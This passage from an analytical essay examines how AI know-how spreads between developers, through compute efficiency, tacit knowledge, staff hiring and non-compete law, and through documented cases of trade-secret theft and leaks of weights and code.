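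Mertens and colleagues tested for something like this by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The estimated effect rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. Methods that work better at scale would produce such a rise, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out no change.

Other methods matter because they make a large run possible at all. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipe and each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data was worth 12 times more compute and better recipes only 3.7 times. Patel and Han don't conclude that the work on recipes was unimportant. In their view it mainly let developers use more compute, by keeping large runs stable and stopping them from running out of memory. The regression would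 credit that contribution to compute, although a company with the chips and without the know-how could not have made the run. (Multiplied together, the two gains come to less than a factor of two a year. That is below the other estimates, as one would expect if some gains appear only at scale.)

Discovering better methods also takes compute. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. The regression counts only the compute used to train each model, so the compute a developer used to find its methods shows up as better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the claim about algorithms. A company can train its best model with a modest run because it has already done many experiments. A competitor that gets the method through a leak doesn't need the chips for those experiments.

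### Can copying close a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that better efficiency closes such a gap only if it helps the company with less compute much more than the one with more. If both learn the same technique and gain equally from it, the gap stays the same. Epoch AI considers three ways in which a company with less compute might come out ahead.

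A company with less compute could invent better methods faster. Scarcity pushes companies to economise, and DeepSeek has developed several well-regarded methods. A small company may also take more risks, because it loses less when a run fails. But testing a method at scale takes compute, and companies with more compute benefit more from methods that improve with scale. Rich companies can also pay for the best researchers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws (the rules that relate compute to performance) and reasoning models, and concludes that companies with more compute probably have the advantage in inventing methods.

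A follower could copy the leader's methods, and this has happened, in some cases within months. But large companies also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers, studying their open-weight models and hiring their staff. Copying takes time, too, even when the follower knows exactly what to do. Epoch AI supposes that a new training run takes three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from others, they still have to pay for research.

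Finally, a follower can train on the outputs of the leader's models. This does favor followers, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it could reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. It concludes that compute-poor companies probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage at the frontier, but that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this.

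The argument about symmetry is weaker for secrets that only the leader has. In the example of the 40-fold lead, the leader gains nothing when its methods leak, because it already uses them, while the follower's disadvantage shrinks from 40-fold to tenfold. Copying can eliminate the part of a lead that comes from knowledge, but a follower needs better methods than the leader's, or help from the leader's models, to offset the part that comes from chips.

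Real lags are shorter than a tenfold gap in compute would suggest. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would match the leader's present level once methods had improved tenfold. That would take about 15 months if methods improve sixfold a year, and about seven if they improve sixtyfold. More chips would shorten the wait. Open-weight models were only four to six months behind in early 2026. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Methods that improve sixfold a year get less than twice as good in 4.3 months. The remaining factor of five must have another explanation, such as DeepSeek's own inventions, its use of OpenAI's outputs, a narrow choice of benchmarks or an overestimate for o1.

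Another explanation, from Kaplan's figures, is that companies differ less in the computing power they use for a single training run than in the total they own. A leader may own ten times as many chips and use most of them for experiments and customers. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 operations, many more companies can afford the final run than can afford the research behind it. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then have cut the requirement to a third. If so, a company that had those methods could train an equally good model with 10^26.

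## Why is some engineering know-how hard to copy?

A company that learns a rival's training method may still get worse results from it. Training a large model takes many small decisions, and some of them depend on tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, drew attention to this kind of knowledge in the 1960s. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they stay upright, and people don't learn to ride from a manual. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, Polanyi thought that science also depends on such knowledge, including the hunches and informed guesses that guide exploratory work.

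### Lasers, crystals and bombs

The best-known test of the idea concerns the TEA laser, a type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Everyone with a working laser had spent time with someone else who had one, which Collins later called "a very clean result" in a published conversation (Fetz and Collins).

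Circuit diagrams showed laser builders which parts to connect but not where to place them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. A newcomer would naturally leave it on the bench, and the wire to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

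Even the experts did not fully understand the laser. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked. One group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. Experts could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One of those copying the laser found the electrodes impossible to make, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

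Collins found the British laboratories by asking each one to name others, which could have missed a team that worked alone. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no such team. The sample is still small. The laboratories were also competing and held things back, so some of the missing knowledge wasn't tacit. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth."

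Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later divided what people learn on a laboratory visit into five kinds:

- concealed knowledge, which the hosts keep to themselves or a journal has no room to print
- details that the hosts don't think to mention and the visitors don't know to ask about
- things people have to see or feel for themselves
- habits that matter although the hosts don't realise it
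- skills that nobody can spell out, such as speaking one's native language correctly.

Only concealed knowledge would leak in full if somebody simply decided to talk.

Collins's main example is a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once set vibrating. For about 20 years, a Moscow group reported values of up to 400 million on the usual scale, while nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million. A team in Glasgow passed 100 million in 1999, after a year of exchange visits. The crystal hangs from a thread that needs a little grease. According to an editorial in *Nature*, the Western researchers had tried various lubricants for years before they noticed that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear to grease it. Cold War distrust also contributed to the delay, so tacit knowledge does not account for all 20 years.

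Tacit knowledge can also die out. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Unlike knowledge written in books, a skill survives only if people practise it and pass it on. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might vanish, and later designers would have to reinvent the bomb. Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The physicists already understood the principle, and the first plan provided for 18 of them and 20 assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because tasks that had looked routine, such as adapting a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, turned out to be hard.

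A design can be hard to copy even when spies have supplied the details. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. But the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so some of the delay came from a shortage of material. In AI, a shortage of chips makes it just as hard to measure how much of a delay comes from missing know-how.

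MacKenzie and Spinardi also gave three reasons not to exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge. Newcomers can learn from earlier nuclear weapons programmes how hard the task is, they can learn many of the same skills in neighbouring fields such as civilian nuclear power, and a crude weapon may be much easier to build. AI companies trying to catch up with a leader have similar advantages. They know from the leader's products what is possible, they can recruit from a large research field, and a somewhat worse model may be good enough to sell.

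### Why followers need their own research

A company can have all the relevant papers and still be unable to use them. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) uses its title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argues that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows. For instance, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Earlier studies had also found that firms that did their own research were better at using other people's findings, so research produces discoveries and also improves a firm's ability to copy.

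Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm needs more than one well-informed employee to absorb outside knowledge, because colleagues need some of the same background to understand what that person tells them. A firm that neglects a field early on may therefore be unable to build expertise in it later.

If the same is true of AI, a follower can't avoid all of the leader's research spending, because it has to run its own experiments to judge which published methods are worth trying and to notice when its version of one is broken. That may be partly why MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend so heavily on experiments, even though they can read everyone else's papers. It could also explain why DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview so quickly, if its researchers were already working on reasoning models.

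### What training reports leave out

Published reports on training language models show only what worked and leave out late-night debugging and sudden failures, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, who contributed to the guide, mentions a bug that damaged a training run for days without being noticed. The bug was in the code that split the model's calculations across chips. Tunstall thinks most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

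DeepSeek's reports are among the most detailed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of layers in each model, the number of experts in each layer and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. It is much vaguer about the training data, which came to more than 32 trillion tokens. The data included mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but the report doesn't give the proportions. A follower could rebuild the network from this description but wouldn't know what mix of data to train it on. That may hold the follower back, since better data improved Patel and Han's small models more than better recipes did.

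DeepSeek explains the order of the training stages more fully. Training began with stretches of text 4,000 tokens long, which were extended to 16,000, then 64,000, then a million. The smaller of its two models used ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens and switched to selective attention, which takes less computation, when the stretches reached 64,000. For the larger model, DeepSeek reveals only that the stage with ordinary attention was longer. A rival would have to guess how much longer or test several durations.

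Data proportions and stage lengths are both concealed knowledge in Collins's sense, because an employee could write them down in a few lines. DeepSeek's account of its training failures describes something closer to tacit knowledge. The runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's prediction error. Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and found two remedies. One stops the part that chooses the experts from updating in step with the rest of the network, and the other suppresses the extreme values directly. DeepSeek published both but acknowledged that it does not fully understand why they work. Other developers can use them, but if the spikes come back in a larger model, they will have no theory for working out what to change.

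Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error during training, have been a problem for years. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) lists incidents from the reports on GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, including a PaLM run that engineers had to restart from earlier saved copies of the model. A sentence like that gives the remedy but not the signs that convinced the engineers to use it. They had to decide whether the error would come down by itself, and a wrong guess either way wastes compute.

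Hardware failures call for the same kind of judgement, and training logs are a better guide to them than papers. When Meta released OPT-175B, its 2022 counterpart to GPT-3, it also published the project's full logbook. The Next Web's *Don't expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* quotes Meta as saying that the log shows how much human work a run takes when the equipment or the training becomes unstable. Anyone can study how Meta's engineers responded to each problem, but doing so doesn't give them the same experience as dealing with one.

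Engineers rarely publish their failed experiments, although doing so saves readers a lot of work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an account of getting the smaller DeepSeek model to run well on AMD chips, includes a table of them. In one, the engineers converted the weights from four bits to eight in advance, so that the chips would not have to unpack them during use. One step then took 10.45 milliseconds instead of 7.23, because the chips had to move twice as much data. The idea sounds sensible, so without the table the next team would probably try it too.

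A sense of which small-scale results will hold at full scale may be the hardest know-how to write down. Large runs are too expensive for testing most ideas, so developers test them only on small models. If a method helps much more in a large run than in a small one, as in Davidson's example, a researcher who tested it only on a small model would probably drop it. People who have watched many ideas succeed or fail at scale can make better guesses. Collins has recently made a similar argument about science in general. In an article with Thorne that *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises, he argues that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by using knowledge formed in conversation within small groups of experts.

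### Slow followers and fast ones

If know-how matters a great deal, some developers with plenty of money and access to published methods should still fall behind, and a few have. In 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta and Amazon's Ergo were both further behind the frontier than Moonshot's models of the same time, even though Moonshot has to work around US export controls on the best chips. Both American companies could use the methods DeepSeek had been publishing for well over a year.

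But outsiders don't know how much compute Amazon and xAI used for those models. The companies may also have started late, had worse data or chosen a smaller model that is cheaper to run. These examples show that a rich company can fall behind, but not that a lack of experience was the cause.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are also the best evidence that whatever tacit knowledge the American leaders had did not keep competitors far behind. Both companies were founded in 2023, so they had little time to build up experience, yet by 2026 they were months rather than years behind. They did much of their own research, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect of successful followers, and they may also have trained on the outputs of stronger models.

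The attempts to match GPT-3 are older but better documented. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, concluded that lack of compute was the largest obstacle and lack of expertise the second largest. OpenAI had not released its training software, so other developers needed a substitute. Nvidia provided much of it with Megatron-LM, a free program for training large models on many chips at once. Meta used the program to train OPT-175B, and several smaller groups used it for their own models. A graduate student who had replicated the earlier GPT-2 said that a high-school student with enough money could do the same with Nvidia's code. Sid Black, who helped build a 20-billion-weight model at the research collective EleutherAI, found the program frustrating and slow to adapt but was glad to have it.

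Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days to produce OPT-175B, including 33 days of training. The compute, including trial runs, probably cost about $6 million, compared with about $49 million for GPT-3. A lack of know-how can't have been a large barrier for Meta by then. But OPT-175B came out two years after GPT-3, when chips and software had improved, and a developer that takes two years to match a model is not keeping up with the frontier.

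### How far does the laser analogy hold?

Nobody could copy a TEA laser exactly, because nobody knew which of its features mattered. Software doesn't have this problem, since a copied program is identical to the original whether or not anyone understands it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition from MacKenzie and Spinardi in which explicit knowledge includes anything people can put into words or symbols and store in a computer file. Training code is therefore explicit knowledge, even if few people can follow it. Collins expected "turnkey" equipment to replace some tacit skills, and Megatron-LM is close to a turnkey tool.

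Software also makes trial and error cheap, at least on a small scale. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an AI system that reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its method. They sorted the missing details by what the system needs in order to fill them in:

| Available to the system | What it can now work out |
|---|---|
| The paper alone | Whatever the paper states clearly |
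| Plus papers and code from related work it cites | Details that experts in the field take for granted |
| Plus errors and results from its own attempts | Details that people learn through practice |
| Plus code and results from many similar projects | Habits shared by the whole field |

On 40 recent papers, the system's code came within about 10% of the official code's performance on average, so a machine can recover much of what ordinary papers leave out. The result is weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody can recover, because Li and colleagues count a detail as tacit only if the system could work it out with all four kinds of material. It is also little evidence about frontier training runs. Researchers can cheaply repeat an ordinary experiment until it works, but few companies can afford several attempts at a frontier model. Rivals also don't publish the code that the system would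 need for comparison.

Even with an exact copy of a model, engineers may struggle to make it run fast on different chips. The engineers in the AMD project had the complete DeepSeek model and still needed many attempts. Moving a model to different chips sometimes goes smoothly. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a training run for the same model on 128 Huawei chips completed all 800 steps without a numerical failure. But that run only adjusted a finished model with a set of 50,000 examples, which is far easier than training one from scratch.

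The bigger limitation is that copying last year's training run only reproduces last year's model. To do better, a follower has to change the data, the size of the model or the chips, which takes judgement that the files don't contain. The laser builders had a similar problem. Canadian firms were soon selling finished TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Buying the laser didn't teach the laboratory how to build one, much as downloading an open-weight model doesn't teach a company how to train one.

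AI know-how is probably easier to copy than laser-building was, because more of it is in files and much of the rest is concealed rather than tacit, so a careless remark could give it away. The tacit part mostly spreads when people change jobs, though AI agents that log their work may turn more of it into text. Even lasers could be copied quickly. According to Collins, a British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced kind of TEA laser no more than six months after the Canadians. Open-weight models now lag the frontier by about as long.

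### Separating know-how from compute

Know-how is hard to measure because compute can partly replace it. A team that doesn't know the right settings can find them through failed runs if it has enough compute. Suppose an experienced team gets a model right on its second attempt and a newcomer on its sixth, and every attempt takes the same compute. An outsider who sees only the totals would conclude that the newcomer's model needed three times as much compute. If the newcomer had enough compute for only four attempts, it would seem to have failed for lack of compute, although the experienced team would have succeeded with half as much.

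Seeing what a developer does with a sudden increase in compute can help show whether it had lacked know-how or chips. EleutherAI wanted to replicate GPT-3, but the free chips it had from Google were not enough. It trained its 20-billion-parameter model after the cloud company CoreWeave gave it more. French research agencies provided €3 million worth of computing for BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project. Both teams could do much more once they had the chips, so compute had been the main constraint. This test would be more informative today with a developer close to the frontier.

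Another test is whether a team improves with practice. If it trains two similar models with the same methods and chips, and the second run needs fewer restarts, the team has learned something. Practice would not ease a shortage of chips. Outsiders could see such an improvement in logs like Meta's if developers published them for successive runs.

The follower may lack a secret rather than experience or chips. If it catches up soon after someone publishes a data mixture, the missing knowledge was concealed, not tacit. If two followers have the same chips and instructions, and only the one with experienced staff succeeds, tacit knowledge is the better explanation. Collins could make that comparison because he could see whose laser worked and ask whom they had visited. To make it for AI, researchers would need to know how much compute each developer used, including on failed runs, which companies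 seldom disclose.

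## What do rivals gain by hiring staff or stealing files?

A researcher who changes jobs brings the methods they remember and the tacit knowledge needed to use them, while a stolen file contains only what somebody wrote down. Experienced staff are therefore probably the most valuable thing one AI company can lawfully get from another.

### Who has moved where

Meta made the most expensive attempt to hire rivals' researchers. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, and that summer the company set up a research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg sent Meta's employees a memo naming 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Shengjia Zhao, who soon became the group's chief scientist.

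The group released Muse Spark in April 2026, about nine months after the memo. Even with the new staff, the model was about four months behind the frontier. That was a respectable recovery, but Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, so outsiders can't tell how much of the recovery came from the recruits.

Founders also move between companies, and some return to a former employer, which then gains whatever they learned while away. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google to start Character.AI and returned in 2024 as part of a deal worth about $2.7 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several ex-colleagues. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta in October 2025, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, rejoined OpenAI in January 2026.

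The best counts of staff moves come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. Its 2025 *State of Talent Report* found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. OpenAI had better public models than Anthropic for most of that year, so more people were moving from the leader to a follower, which later took the lead. Recruits may have brought knowledge that helped Anthropic get ahead, but they may also have joined because they expected it to do well.

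Staff also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI doubts that these exchanges favour followers much, because although some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer with much less compute, others go the opposite way, especially from universities to rich companies. But followers can learn more than leaders even when equal numbers move each way. Suppose a leader has ten secrets, a follower has four different ones, and each hires someone who knows half of the other's secrets. The follower learns five secrets and the leader learns two, so the leader's advantage falls from six secrets to three. Followers lose this benefit only if many more people join leaders than leave them.

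Higher pay helps leading companies keep their researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably spreads far more research knowledge between companies in San Francisco than from San Francisco to Beijing or Hangzhou.

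### What an employee may take along

California makes it unusually easy for researchers to join a competitor, and someone who leaves OpenAI can start at Anthropic within days. Since 1872, the state has refused to enforce non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor. Since 2024, the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states. California's courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets judges in some states stop people from taking a job where they would almost certainly use their old employer's secrets.

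British employers have more control. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Employers can also put people on garden leave, paying them to stay at home through a long notice period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using six-month non-competes for some British staff and year-long ones for some senior researchers.

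A six-month wait before joining a rival can destroy much of the value of what a researcher knows. If developers' compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves about 2.4-fold in six months. A researcher who knew a method worth a factor of two might find that the new employer had already gained as much in other ways. The researcher's skill would lose value much more slowly. Such a wait slows leaks but doesn't stop them, and it applies only to the part of a company that works in Britain.

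California does protect trade secrets. Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, from a law firm that specialises in such cases, concludes that the weights of frontier models and the methods for training them comfortably qualify. Employees may take their general skills to a new job, but not these secrets. A memorised secret can count too, though a former employer will find it much harder to prove that the person used it.

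### xAI against OpenAI

The biggest test of these rules in AI began in August 2025, when xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to the complaint, Li sold about $7 million of company shares and quit three days later to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li then admitted in writing, with a lawyer present, that he had taken secrets about its Grok models and tried to conceal it (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). Within a week, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case (Bloomberg Law, *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe*, 2025).

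In September xAI sued OpenAI as well, claiming that it had poached xAI's staff and encouraged them to bring source code. OpenAI (2025) denied this in its answer to the court and said its recruiting was lawful. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She accepted that Li and another engineer had copied source code to their own devices, but found no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do so, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. xAI's lawyers objected that they could not have such evidence before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents.

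Lin dismissed the amended suit on 15 June 2026, this time permanently. xAI had pointed to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, but did not show that he had disclosed any secrets in it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had also objected to OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects. Lin called such questions a routine part of hiring and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

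This last part of the ruling matters most for leaks. A company that hires a rival's researcher can ask what they worked on and put them on the same problem. It must not use copied files or specific secrets, but much of the useful knowledge lies between a specific secret and a general skill. A researcher who knows that an approach failed at scale can avoid trying it again, and a court is unlikely to hear about it.

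The dismissal doesn't prove that OpenAI learned nothing, because the court never had to decide whether OpenAI had used xAI's code. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls that one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model doesn't reveal which methods were used to train it, so xAI would have had to find the evidence in OpenAI's code and records. The ruling also left open what Li himself may owe xAI.

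OpenAI was ahead of xAI on the Epoch index at the time, so if xAI's claim was right, the code would have gone from a follower to the leader. That fits Epoch AI's point that staff moves don't always help the company that is behind.

### How fast secrets spread in other industries

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in 13 industries how soon rivals learned about their work. Rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products. Information reached rivals through employees who changed jobs, as well as through suppliers, customers, patents and informal conversations between engineers.

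A training method is a process, so Mansfield's figures would suggest that a good one stays private for about a year. Rival AI companies have recently caught up much faster than that. They may have heard about the methods sooner than the firms Mansfield studied did, or they may have caught up without learning them, since a company can match a model's scores by other means.

A company that knows about a rival's invention still needs time and money to copy it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products and found that imitators spent on average about 65% as much money as the innovator and took about 70% as long. The products were mostly drugs, chemicals and electronics, which need factories and sometimes official approval, so software should be quicker to copy.

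A few studies isolate the effect of hiring. In *Productivity Spillovers Across Firms Through Worker Mobility*, Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012) used Danish manufacturing records to follow workers who moved from more productive firms to less productive ones. They estimate that these hires raised the average firm's productivity by 0.35% a year, with larger gains from more educated and skilled workers. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that after Michigan accidentally made non-competes enforceable in 1985, inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers than inventors in states that still banned non-competes.

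These effects are small next to the gaps between AI companies. Research spillovers as a whole look larger. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. But market value is a poor guide to model quality, and all these numbers are averages over ordinary firms and workers. A researcher who knows how to get a large training run to work may be worth far more to an AI company than a typical recruit is to a Danish manufacturer, and Meta's offers suggest that it thought so.

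### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Hiring staff takes time and leaves a public record. Stealing files can avoid both, but what a rival gains depends on what the files contain.

Suppose a follower is six months behind and steals the weights of the leader's best model. It catches up the same day if it has enough chips to run the model. But three months later the leader releases a new model, and the follower still doesn't know how to train one as good, so it would have to steal again to catch up. If the follower instead steals a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, it gains nothing until its next training run. From then on, the theft saves it half the compute on every run, until the point when it would have found the method itself.

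Leaked model weights can become outdated within weeks. In January 2024, someone at one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had given to a few early users. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak but said the model was old. Mistral released a stronger one the following month.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument about this difference in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to train the model. He considered algorithmic secrets more important at the time because developers were already working out the methods for much stronger models. He expected algorithms to improve about threefold a year. If American companies kept their secrets, he thought, they would gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute,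 which is two to four years of work at that rate of progress.

Aschenbrenner did not expect AI companies to keep their secrets. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks, and discussed them at parties. He thought companies could fix this, since only a few dozen people needed the details of any one breakthrough. He compared AI companies to trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though a rival could learn them in an hour's conversation. The comparison slightly overstates how well companies in California could keep secrets, because many trading firms elsewhere can make departing staff wait a year before joining a rival.

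Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. China did stay months rather than years behind. Theft is only one possible reason, and it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also made inventions of its own.

By his own reasoning, his case for putting secrets ahead of weights has also weakened since 2024. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, because a country that was far behind could use it to start its own rapid progress. No model could do much of that research when he wrote, but the leaders' internal models now do a growing share of it. A stolen model would still fall behind newer ones, but in the meantime it could help the thief build its replacement.

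### What is known to have got out

In the most thoroughly documented theft, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI supercomputers, the machines and software that Google uses to train large models. The theft involved neither model weights nor a recipe for a language model. Ding uploaded the pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). By then Ding had founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Prosecutors pointed to documents showing plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform for Chinese use, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

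In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the trial had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding has appealed. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities linked to it.

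It is not clear that any rival gained from this. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer has an interest in saying so, but no published account of the trial describes a working system that Zhisuan built from Google's designs. To build one, Zhisuan would also have needed many chips and people who knew how to connect them.

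In a newer case, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder behind the television in the executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, writes that the room regularly hosted discussions of unpublished research and product plans. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, and that he had ties to the Saudi government. No court has convicted Alfozan. Even if the allegations are true, the recorder seems to have been in place for only about two days.

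The New York Times also reported in July 2024 that an outside hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of their technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but an attack like that yields the kind of information Aschenbrenner worried about. OpenAI did not tell the public for over a year.

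In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine software update. Copies of the code, about half a million lines, spread within hours. Competitors could see how the tool gives a model instructions, manages memory and checks permissions, as well as features that Anthropic had not yet released. The leak contained no model weights or training methods. Rivals could use the code to improve their own coding tools, but it would not have helped them much to train a better model.

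These cases probably make theft look clumsier than it is. Companies catch careless thieves more easily than careful ones, and a government that had broken into a developer's network would try hard to stay unnoticed. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed in 2024 that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Nobody has published evidence of theft on anything near that scale. If he were right, Chinese developers would probably have trailed by little more than the length of a training run. They have at times come close to that, so his claim is hard to rule out.

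### How much time did the atomic spies save?

The Soviet bomb project is the best-studied case of a follower that stole a leader's technical secrets. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies sent the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The material included drawings of machinery and plans for a uranium plant, not just general ideas. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, but several of them held important posts.

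The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spies the test would have come two to three years later, in 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, counting from the first American test, the Soviet Union took about 60 to 67% of the time it would have needed without spies, which is close to the 70% that Mansfield and his colleagues found for ordinary products. The match may be a coincidence, since Soviet work began before 1945 and Holloway's dates are an informed guess.

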